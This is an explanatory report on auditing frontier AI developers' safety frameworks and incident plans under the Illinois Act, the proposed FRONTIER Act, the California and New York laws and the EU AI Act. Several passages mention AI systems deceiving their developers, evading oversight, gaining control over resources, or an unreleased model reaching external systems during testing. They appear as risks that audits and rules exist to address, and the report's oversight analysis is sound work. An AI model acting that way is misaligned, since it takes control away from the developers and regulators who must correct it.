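# Auditing AI developers' safety and incident response plans

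## What the plans contain and what an audit of them asks

Companies that build the most capable AI models write plans for keeping those models from causing a catastrophe, and regulators and independent auditors have begun to check the plans. The main document is the safety framework, which legislators usually call a "frontier AI framework". It describes how a developer will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the state's AI safety bill filed in May 2026, defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon could meet that definition, as could a model that evades its developer's control, but a chatbot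 that gives bad tax advice would not.

Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer names the capabilities that worry it, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, sets a threshold for each, and tests its models against the thresholds. When a model approaches or crosses one, the developer must have security in place for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which effectively give anyone who copies them the model itself) and limits on what users can get the model to do. If these protections are not ready, the developer holds the model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

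An auditor cannot assume that a plan contains all of these parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include protections for deployed models and some form of accountability, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The comparison records whether each element is present and does not assess its quality. With only twelve frameworks, auditing every developer may be feasible, depending on how much work each audit takes.

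The incident response plan is the written procedure for detecting, containing, reporting and learning from a safety incident. It may be a chapter of the safety framework or a separate internal document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on "critical safety incidents", which covers detection, triage, investigation, response and external reporting. Developers are legally required to report critical safety incidents to the authorities, and each law has its own definition of the term. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), if xAI determines that leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, it may shut the system down until it has a more targeted response. Before the laws were passed, *Deployment corrections* (2023) urged developers to build the capacity to restrict models already in use, since pre-release checks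 miss some dangers and others appear only when the developer improves a model after release.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first of these frameworks, took effect on 19 September 2023, though no law required it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". It says the most notable part is the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever Anthropic's models advance beyond its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

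Governments took up the practice the next spring. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no protection could keep a risk below that point. By METR's count, four more companies have joined since. The commitments were still voluntary, and a company that broke them faced little beyond bad publicity.

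California then made the framework a legal duty for large developers, and New York and Illinois followed. The three laws share a core, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sets out: developers must have a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, and the state attorney general enforces all of it. Illinois went further. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 obliges large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not. (A large frontier developer, in Illinois, is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had annual revenue above $500 million.)

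The content of the plans changed less than the penalties for breaking them. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other developers already did, with monetary penalties for developers that failed to keep the commitments in their frameworks. In the wording METR reproduces, California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer can do all of this with a weak framework. It can also lower its legal exposure by promising less, and an auditor should keep that incentive in mind when reading the wording of any commitment.

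The laws have also increased the number of documents. Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in addition to its older Preparedness Framework, which the company still treats as the foundation and which includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A developer may therefore have two plans, only one of which carries a legal duty.

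### Three questions about one promise

Suppose a developer promises to roll back a dangerous model quickly by replacing it with an earlier, safer version. A reviewer can ask whether the promise is in the plan, whether the developer keeps it, and whether keeping it would be enough. These questions need different evidence, and the reviewer can infer little about the others from a good answer to one.

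Checking whether the promise is in the plan takes careful reading. The closest passage in xAI's framework of June 2026 is the one about shutting systems down. Under it, xAI "will" investigate critical incidents and "will" give the authorities an incident report when the law requires one, but it "may" revoke the accounts of users involved, "may" shut a system down and "may" carry out a post-mortem. A developer could comply with that text without ever shutting anything down. To check a commitment, a reviewer needs it to specify a trigger, a person with the authority to act and a time limit. A hypothetical plan might state that the head of safety can order a rollback at any hour and that engineers complete it within four hours.

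A reviewer can check whether the developer keeps a promise of that kind. The reviewer can find out whether the head of safety has the authority to act without the chief executive's agreement, whether an earlier version of the model is ready to run, and how long the last rollback or drill took. The head of safety's authority, the earlier version kept ready and the drills are all controls, which are specific, checkable measures that each carry out part of the plan.

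A developer can keep its promise to roll back a model within four hours and still fail to prevent harm. If someone uses the model in a cyberattack that lasts forty minutes, a rollback three hours after it starts is too late. The four hours may also start too late. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, and adds that published frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when loss of control should set off an emergency response. Taking the trigger from the law would hardly help, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the Illinois amendment involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A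 rollback also works only on copies that the developer runs. *Deployment corrections* excludes openly released models because the developer has no practical way to enforce restrictions on them, and the same is true of stolen models.

A compliance review checks whether the developer does what its plan, or the law, says. For the rollback, it checks whether the plan contains any passage on incidents that the law requires, and whether the developer followed that passage. An adequacy review checks whether the plan, if followed, would reduce the risk enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, though it also counts how a developer implements its framework as part of adequacy. Companies had already agreed in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in assessing both "the adequacy of their safety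 framework" and "their adherence to that framework" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, full text reproduced by AGORA, 2024).

A developer can therefore pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. For example, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required a model to have a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of how often a model lies, before it could be released. A model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would have met this condition. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the choice of test was a more basic problem than the lenient threshold, because MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. That is one critic's judgment, and an adequacy reviewer would want to hear xAI's response to it. A compliance reviewer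 would report compliance after confirming that xAI ran the test, that the result was under one half and that the release came afterwards, without considering whether the test or the threshold was suitable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor had a mandate to examine. Most readers will take a headline that a developer "passed its safety audit" to mean that its plans are adequate, but the audit in the Illinois amendment assesses only compliance.

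### How an audit differs from other checks

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a methodical examination of evidence by someone qualified to judge it. The auditor examines an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, so that other people have grounds to believe those claims or to trust that the organization meets applicable standards. An audit of a developer's plans can include a compliance review, an adequacy review or both. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for voluntary checks against a company's own policy and reserve "audit" for more formal work, often on legal obligations, which typically gives a higher level of assurance. Because usage varies, it is safer to rely on a description of what the reviewer did than on the label.

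People most often confuse an audit with a model evaluation, which measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as how much it helps a novice make a known pathogen. An auditor treats the evaluation result as one piece of evidence, and asks whether the developer ran the test when its framework required it, whether it made a serious effort to bring out the model's full abilities, who saw the result, and whether the protections were in place before the release. A developer can have excellent evaluations and still fail an audit because nobody acted on the findings.

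Internal reviewers examine much the same material as auditors, but they answer to the company. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. An auditor can test whether OpenAI followed this process as described. The process cannot replace an audit, because leaders who want to release a model can overrule the advisory group if it wants a delay.

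A regulator's inspector works for the state, and the findings can lead directly to enforcement. The auditor in the Illinois amendment is a private party whom the developer hires and pays, on terms that must not depend on the outcome. This auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the attorney general receives a redacted copy of the report. The auditor cannot order a rollback or impose a fine. Brundage and colleagues describe auditing as a complement to internal safety work and to regulation, and they add that the auditor needs meaningful standards to apply.

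### Why the developer's own account is not enough

Anyone can easily check a few of the promises. In a draft framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) promised to release an updated version within three months, but the finished framework is dated 20 August 2025. An auditor can infer little about danger from this delay.

Most commitments leave no such public trace. An outsider cannot see whether the head of safety has the authority to order a rollback, or whether engineers put real effort into a test. Homewood and colleagues call this an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including the company's own board, senior managers and staff on other projects. Without an outside check, all of these people depend on the developer's self-reports.

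The developer also has commercial reasons to read its own plan generously. Phrases such as "sufficiently minimized" need interpretation, and the people who interpret them work for a company with a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams face internal pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. In *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, VentureBeat's article on the 2023 policy, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that a company that both releases and tests models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy".

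Developers can also rewrite the plan. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, OpenAI began preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A responsible developer should revise its plan after an incident, but a developer could also use a revision to quietly drop a commitment it found burdensome. An auditor therefore needs to know when each version was in force.

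The same episode also provides some evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards, which suggests that a developer will sometimes accept a significant delay without an auditor present. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because most of the cases that become public are ones that companies choose to announce.

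Homewood and colleagues write that outside checks can leak sensitive information, take up staff time, incur fees and, when the result is wrong, create a false sense of security. The evidence that such checks improve safety is still indirect. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by British and American government institutes that found problems which developers fixed before release, but those tests evaluated models rather than safety plans. For compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues rely on research from other fields, in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. When they wrote, in 2025, only Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had committed to commissioning such reviews of their frameworks, and Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on how to carry one out.

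## Settling what the auditor is empowered to check

An auditor's authority comes from a law or from a contract with the developer, and that law or contract determines which questions the auditor can ask, which records the developer must hand over and who reads the result. At the start of December 2026, Illinois was the only American state that required developers by law to hire an auditor for their safety plans, and the requirement had not yet taken effect. A bill in Congress would create two kinds of outside review and, as introduced, override the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York. In the European Union, the European Commission can examine developers itself.

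### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as Senate Bill 315, places the audit duty on large frontier developers. Section 10 requires each of them to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how the developer approaches ten matters:

- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
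- setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
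- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

Incident response is on the list, so a framework that omits it would break the law. However, the Act does not require a separate incident response plan or specify what the framework must say about incident response, such as a containment time or a schedule of drills.

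The audit clause, Section 10(d), calls for an independent audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Besides requiring a framework, Section 10 requires the developer to review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15 and whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the audit does not directly cover either.

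Two law firms describe the audit more broadly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, as does Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor who relies on either summary may ask for records that the developer can refuse to provide, while one who reads the clause strictly may never check whether the developer reported an incident on time. But if the developer's framework includes a promise to report incidents by the legal deadline, a late report breaks the framework, which Section 10 requires the developer to follow. The auditor should look for such a promise before treating incident reporting as out of scope.

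Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The report goes to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. All frontier developers have these duties, whatever their revenue, but the section on civil penalties names only the large ones.

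The developer chooses the auditor. Illinois does not license auditors for this work or keep a register of them. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count, but a large consulting contract with it might not. A developer may keep the same auditor indefinitely. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act does not name any.

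The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. The clause mentions only materials, so the auditor has no express right to interview staff or watch a system in operation, although an auditor could argue that a competent audit is impossible without both. The developer may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who accepts such terms should settle in advance how the working papers will support the conclusions.

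The report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to implement the framework
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them
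- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the agency and the attorney general. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the legislature expected them to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through an investigation. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

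A developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it breaks its own framework or fails to commission the audit, publish a compliant document or report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue. A critical audit report carries no penalty of its own, though the attorney general may use it as evidence. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue threshold for coverage under the Act, so bad publicity may well worry a developer more than the fine.

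### Whether the Illinois audit reaches adequacy

The wording of Section 10 mostly supports a compliance review. A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each matter, but the Act does not require the approach to be good. The auditor's recommendations concern processes for ensuring compliance. The attorney general can seek a fine when a developer breaks its framework, but not just because the framework is weak. The section uses the word "adequacy" only for the developer's own review of its mitigations.

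There are also arguments for a broader reading. The Act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and an auditor could reasonably say that a document too vague to mitigate anything doesn't meet that definition. The auditor must also assess internal controls, which is difficult without some judgment of their quality. For instance, to decide whether a head of safety is "empowered", the auditor has to consider what that person would need to do in an emergency. The requirement for technical expertise also suggests that the legislature wanted more than a check that documents exist, although a compliance reviewer would need expertise too, to tell whether staff ran a test properly.

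Section 17, which lets developers comply with Illinois law by following an equivalent federal law, is further evidence. The federal law must require independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act. Whoever drafted Section 17 seems to have thought the Illinois audit already covered both subjects. This may explain why the law firms describe the audit so broadly, but it does not change the instruction in Section 10(d).

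The ban on false statements probably gives an auditor the most scope. The audit covers the ban because it is part of Section 10, and the ban extends to statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. If a developer claims in its framework that a four-hour rollback is enough to contain a cyberattack, but its own exercises show that such attacks finish within an hour, the auditor has grounds to question the claim. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. It can also avoid the problem by promising the rollback without saying whether four hours is enough.

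An Illinois audit is, on balance, a compliance review, though adequacy comes up in the definition of a framework, the internal controls and the truth of the developer's claims. An auditor who wants to give a general opinion on adequacy needs a contract that provides for one, and should keep that opinion separate from the statutory conclusion.

### When the Illinois duties begin

Summaries of the Act give its start as 2027 or 2028, depending on the duty they have in mind. The enrolled text, the version that both chambers passed, settles most of the question:

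| Duty in Illinois | Start date in the enrolled text |
|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement (identity, owners and contacts) and pay the fee | 1 January 2027 |
| Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Retain an independent auditor each year | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer, whichever is later |
| Report critical safety incidents; publish transparency reports | No separate date, so these begin when the Act takes effect |

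The text of the Act sets no general effective date. Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues both give 1 January 2027 as the date. If they are right, developers must report incidents to Illinois for a full year before the first audit duty begins.

The first audit will be hard to time because the framework duty and the audit duty begin on the same day. An auditor who started that day would have no period of compliance to examine. The Act requires the developer to "retain" an auditor annually but sets no deadline for completing the audit. A useful first report may therefore not appear until late 2028 or even 2029, and the contract should set both the period under review and the delivery date. Most of the developers concerned will already have a framework for California, which the auditor can read earlier, but a lapse in 2027 would not breach the Illinois framework duty.

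### A federal bill with a separate test of adequacy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have different reviewers check compliance and adequacy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and classifies them by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending over those 36 months would be large under the bill but too small for the Illinois audit.

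Every large developer would have an annual compliance audit. The drafting follows Illinois closely, including the seven items in the report, but the audit covers compliance with the developer's framework, not with the whole section. The auditor would have more access than in Illinois, because the developer would have to make personnel and systems available as well as documents. The framework would have to cover incident response. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, which have no equivalent in Illinois.

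Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, which in this bill is a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess adequacy. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry. The department would revoke the licence if models the body had verified fell short, unless the body had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer fail to carry it out. This would give the body a strong reason to record every weakness it finds, including minor ones.

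The standard for adequacy is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One natural way to apply this, though the bill does not prescribe it, is to compare expected values. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage and an expected benefit of $5 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, so the model passes easily. Many people would still object to the risk, particularly those who would bear it without sharing in the benefit. The forecast of benefits would presumably also come largely from the developer, so part of the test could rest on a self-report. The department could set stricter rules for assessments.

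The licensed body would report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the body would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the body concluded that new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of the model, at first for up to 45 days and then by renewable orders of 90 days. An auditor in Illinois has no comparable route to an emergency order.

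Ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million each, with every day counting as a new violation. Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. The licensed bodies would have broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it also removes one of the ordinary reasons for an auditor to be careful, leaving the threat of losing its licence as the main one.

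The adequacy duty depends on a market that does not exist yet. It would begin one year after the department first licensed a body with the capacity to take on an engagement, or 90 days after a developer became very large, whichever came later. The duty would never start if no suitable body obtained a licence.

### Preemption and the state of the federal bill

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors intended the clause to cover existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets, though the word "new" might leave room to argue that existing laws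 survive. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses that merely use AI, their protections for minors and their own procurement rules.

The bill has not become law. In early September, LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. That month Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. After Democrats won the House in the November elections, Trahan released a summary of a new version on 19 November. It included "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and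 colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. According to the same report, the new version adds audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

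Much of the published criticism concerns preemption, and some of it addresses a June discussion draft that would have frozen state laws for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter warning that the technology industry would use such a freeze to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, who objected in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July text has no time limit, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

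At the same event Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national standard, saying that inconsistent state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. The cost to small businesses is a weak argument against the frontier laws, because those laws' heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Inconsistent definitions are a more serious problem, and anyone auditing the same developer under several laws will run into them.

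Floor preemption would leave open the difficult question of who decides whether a state law is more protective, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. The Illinois audit covers more duties than the one in the July text but gives the auditor weaker access, so a court could reasonably find either one more protective. Until Congress acts, an auditor should plan for the Illinois law as enacted, and the contract should allow for a change in the audit's legal basis.

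That change could also come from Illinois itself. Under Section 17 of the state's Act, the agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet the conditions for equivalence, and a developer can declare that it will comply with one of them. If the developer then fails to meet that federal standard, the failure counts as a violation of the Illinois Act. Before choosing which text to audit against, the auditor should therefore ask whether the developer has made such a declaration.

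### California and New York

California's law, Senate Bill 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Both use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when life is in imminent danger. California's penalties go up to $1 million, while New York's match those of Illinois.

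Levi and colleagues describe the New York law differently, saying that it also requires more than $100 million in computing costs and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at harm to 100 people, where the other states use 50. Those figures match the bill the New York legislature passed in June 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, so Latham's version is probably current. An auditor working in New York should use the thresholds in the amended statute.

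Instead of requiring an audit, both states require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risks and mitigations, which Latham calls a self-described policy commitment. If a developer promises an annual outside review in its California framework, it has to keep that promise, because the law requires compliance with the framework. The developer would decide what the review covers, and could later remove the promise if it published the change and a justification. The reviewer would have only the access that the contract provides.

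Two other California bills concern certifiers and auditors. Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and early versions gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Critics of such arrangements worry that certifiers will compete for clients by being lenient, since the developer picks the certifier and gains legal protection from its approval. Assembly Bill 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would require a developer to have its safety framework reviewed. An auditor should check the state's legislative record before relying on a designation or enrolment under either bill.

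### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes more substantive duties than the American state laws. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. There is no revenue test. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A provider that describes weak mitigations and applies them faithfully could still be in breach, because the duty is to mitigate the risk.

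A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories to its safety chapter write a framework and, at least once a year, assess whether it is adequate and whether they have followed it. Because providers assess themselves, an outside reviewer should treat the result as a self-report. The Code also sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident to the authorities. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with a ten-day deadline for a death.

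The duties on providers began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

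The AI Act does not require a yearly independent audit of these providers. The Commission chooses whom to examine and when, so a provider may go for years without a full outside review. An expert appointed by the Commission works under its mandate and can assess adequacy where the mandate includes it. A consultant hired by the provider to check its framework against the Code has no such powers, even though both may read the same documents.

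### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so an auditor working under it depends on the contract with the company for access, scope and the right to publish. The accord is also unlikely to count as a federal equivalent in Illinois, because under Section 17 the equivalent must be a law, regulation or guidance document that requires independent audits.

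### The mandates side by side

The table leaves out the accord and the two California bills on certifiers and auditors because none of them would legally require a developer to undergo a review.

| Mandate | Developers covered | Plan must address incident response | Question | Reviewer | Frequency | Readers of the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million annual revenue | Yes | Compliance | Auditor hired by the developer | Yearly, from 2028 | Public, agency and attorney general, all with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
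| FRONTIER Act, audit (bill) | Over 10^26 operations; over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yes | Compliance | Auditor hired by the developer | Yearly | Public and officials, with redactions | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment (bill) | Over 10^26 operations; over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Yes | Adequacy | Licensed independent verification organization | At least every six months | Commerce Department in full; public with redactions | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
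| California SB 53 | Same as Illinois | Yes | Compliance, through enforcement | Attorney general; no audit required | No set interval | No audit report | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as Illinois, on Latham's account | Yes | Compliance, through enforcement | Attorney general; no audit required | No set interval | No audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes, for signatories of the Code | Both | European Commission or experts it appoints | When the Commission decides | Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

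The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. Suppose thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model and nobody is hurt. In Illinois this is not a critical safety incident, because theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so the developer would have 72 hours to report the theft. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days, since the Code treats the loss of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. An auditor who finds an empty incident log has to check it against the definition in each law that applies and any broader definition in the developer's own framework.

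## Choosing the standard for a safety framework

An auditor who knows which questions the mandate allows still needs a benchmark, which is a published standard, guidance document or list of criteria for judging a plan. An Illinois audit relies mainly on the developer's own framework, but an adequacy review needs a benchmark from outside the company.

### The candidates

If a developer has two safety frameworks, an audit against the developer's own framework must specify which one. OpenAI has two, and it wrote the newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), around legal requirements. That framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An auditor who read it alone could miss a failure in a model that only OpenAI's researchers use. The contract should name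 the document, the version and the dates between which it applied.

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code gives an auditor firmer criteria for thresholds than the American laws do. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Without that condition, a developer whose model had passed the highest tier would have no plan for what came next. xAI's old limit on dishonesty, a rate below one in two, was measurable but would not have met the Code on its own, because it concerned how a model tends to behave and not what it can do.

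Microsoft's framework is harder to judge because it uses qualitative levels, such as whether a model gives an expert "meaningful uplift" towards a novel weapon. Microsoft defends these levels as more flexible while the science is still developing. An auditor applying the Code would have to decide whether two competent assessors could reach the same result using that wording. California requires only that a developer describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, so the same text could meet California's requirement but not the Code's.

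METR's comparison of twelve frameworks is a quick way to check a framework for gaps. It covers nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, protections for deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, full elicitation of a model's abilities during testing, the timing of tests, accountability, and updates to the policy. Seven of the twelve developers commit to full elicitation, for example, so a framework without that commitment is behind most of its peers. However, METR counts an element as present even if the developer only states an intention, so it credits all twelve frameworks with "accountability", including some that name nobody as responsible for managing risk.

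An older option is the rubric that Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024, which grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. They did not apply it to any company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, object that a broad criterion such as robustness does not specify which practices would satisfy it. The rubric could still supply the headings of an adequacy opinion, with more detailed criteria under each.

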